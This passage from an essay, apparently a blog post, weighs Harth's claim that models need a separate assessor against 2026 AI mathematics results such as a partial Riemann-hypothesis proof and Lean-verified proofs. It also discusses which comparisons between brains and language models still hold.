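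An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis is a good example of assessment without a separate assessor. In August 2026, Anthropic described how an employee who wasn't a mathematician asked Claude to seriously attempt the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After some encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 Claude agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. Other agents searched for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch.

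They proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros of a certain function that are relevant to the primes lie on one line, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. They didn't prove the full hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros do. The same kind of model produced the ideas and judged them. Harth was right that both jobs matter, but wrong if he thought that models would need a new component to judge ideas well.

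Human experts may still have done some of the most valuable assessment for the final proof. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and guided it towards the right approach. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between this collaboration and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Expert guidance therefore isn't always necessary, although it may have been for the hardest problem.

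### When answers are hard to check

Mathematics is close to ideal for a system that makes many guesses, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Checking has also become much faster. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. Cook (2026) estimated in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that people would have needed roughly 132,800 hours, assuming 800 hours a page. As Gasarch points out, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

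Harth expected models to do worse when nobody can easily tell whether a step is right. His examples include choosing a career, picking a research direction and deciding which interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. He suspects that people who are good at such questions have a talent for seeing which parts of their knowledge are relevant, and that this talent has little to do with IQ. He calls this idea extremely speculative, and suspiciously convenient for someone who is afraid of AI and would like AGI to be far off.

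We have little evidence so far about this kind of problem. METR noticed in 2025 that agents struggled in messy settings without clear feedback, but the models it examined are now very old. Redwood Research's observation covers only software that is easy to verify. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The table makes that combination less surprising. A model that catches 99 percent of its mistakes can go almost 50 times as far as an otherwise identical model that catches half of them. The same model could catch 99 percent of its mistakes when it writes a proof but only half when it plans a business. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will be good at strategy or philosophy.

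Harth thought that forming new concepts would be harder still. People can't reliably take many steps in a row either, he argued, but they pack hundreds of steps into a concept and then use it as a single step. A proof in modern algebra can be three lines long because earlier mathematicians did most of the work when they defined its terms. Models learned those terms from human writing, so producing the proof doesn't show that they could have invented the terms.

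The proofs of 2026 are better evidence that they can. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, said that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical way of encoding information (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Mowshowitz quotes a similar account of the Riemann proof from Alpöge, who had combined two ideas in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Alpöge says that Claude then far outpaced him.

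Harth classed new concepts with reasoning that is hard to verify, since nobody can prove when an idea first appears that it will be useful. But in mathematics a finished proof settles the question later, so a model can try hundreds of ideas and keep the few that lead to a proof. This works less well in philosophy, where there may never be a proof, or in business, where the result may take years.

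A good concept should also help other people think, and the record on this is poor. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI's help. The Riemann proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. They may extract simpler concepts from it over the next few years, but then people, or later models, will have done part of the work Harth had in mind.

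### Which comparisons survive

Harth's objection is a good one against arguments that assume brains and language models improve in the same way, such as the comparison between the village idiot and Einstein. Even if a small change could turn an ordinary brain into a brilliant one, a language model might have nothing corresponding to the part that changed.

The objection also weakens the argument from apes to humans when people use it to predict that a somewhat larger language model will suddenly become far more capable. Extra neurons may be especially useful in a brain because it has internal loops, and adding parameters to a model without adding layers doesn't give it such loops. The argument was already weak for language models because of culture.

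The same reasoning rules out using the brain to set a limit on AI. Even if brains have a separate assessor, an AI may not need one. On problems whose answers computers can check, models without one have already gone much further than Harth expected.

Other comparisons don't depend on how language models reason. The brain still shows that human-level intelligence is possible with far less power and text than AI now uses. Human working time is a useful measure of how long a task is, because a project that takes an expert a month is usually a lot of work for anyone. It is less reliable for short tasks, as the experiment with invented words suggests.

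Byrnes's argument for a jump also still holds, as Harth acknowledged when he made an exception for brain-like AGI. Byrnes thinks that brains use a powerful method that language models lack, so pointing out that the two work differently doesn't rebut him. If anything, a large difference leaves more to discover. How much the discovery would add depends on how capable language models are by then, and since 2025 they have become able to do much of the reasoning that was supposed to need a more brain-like system.
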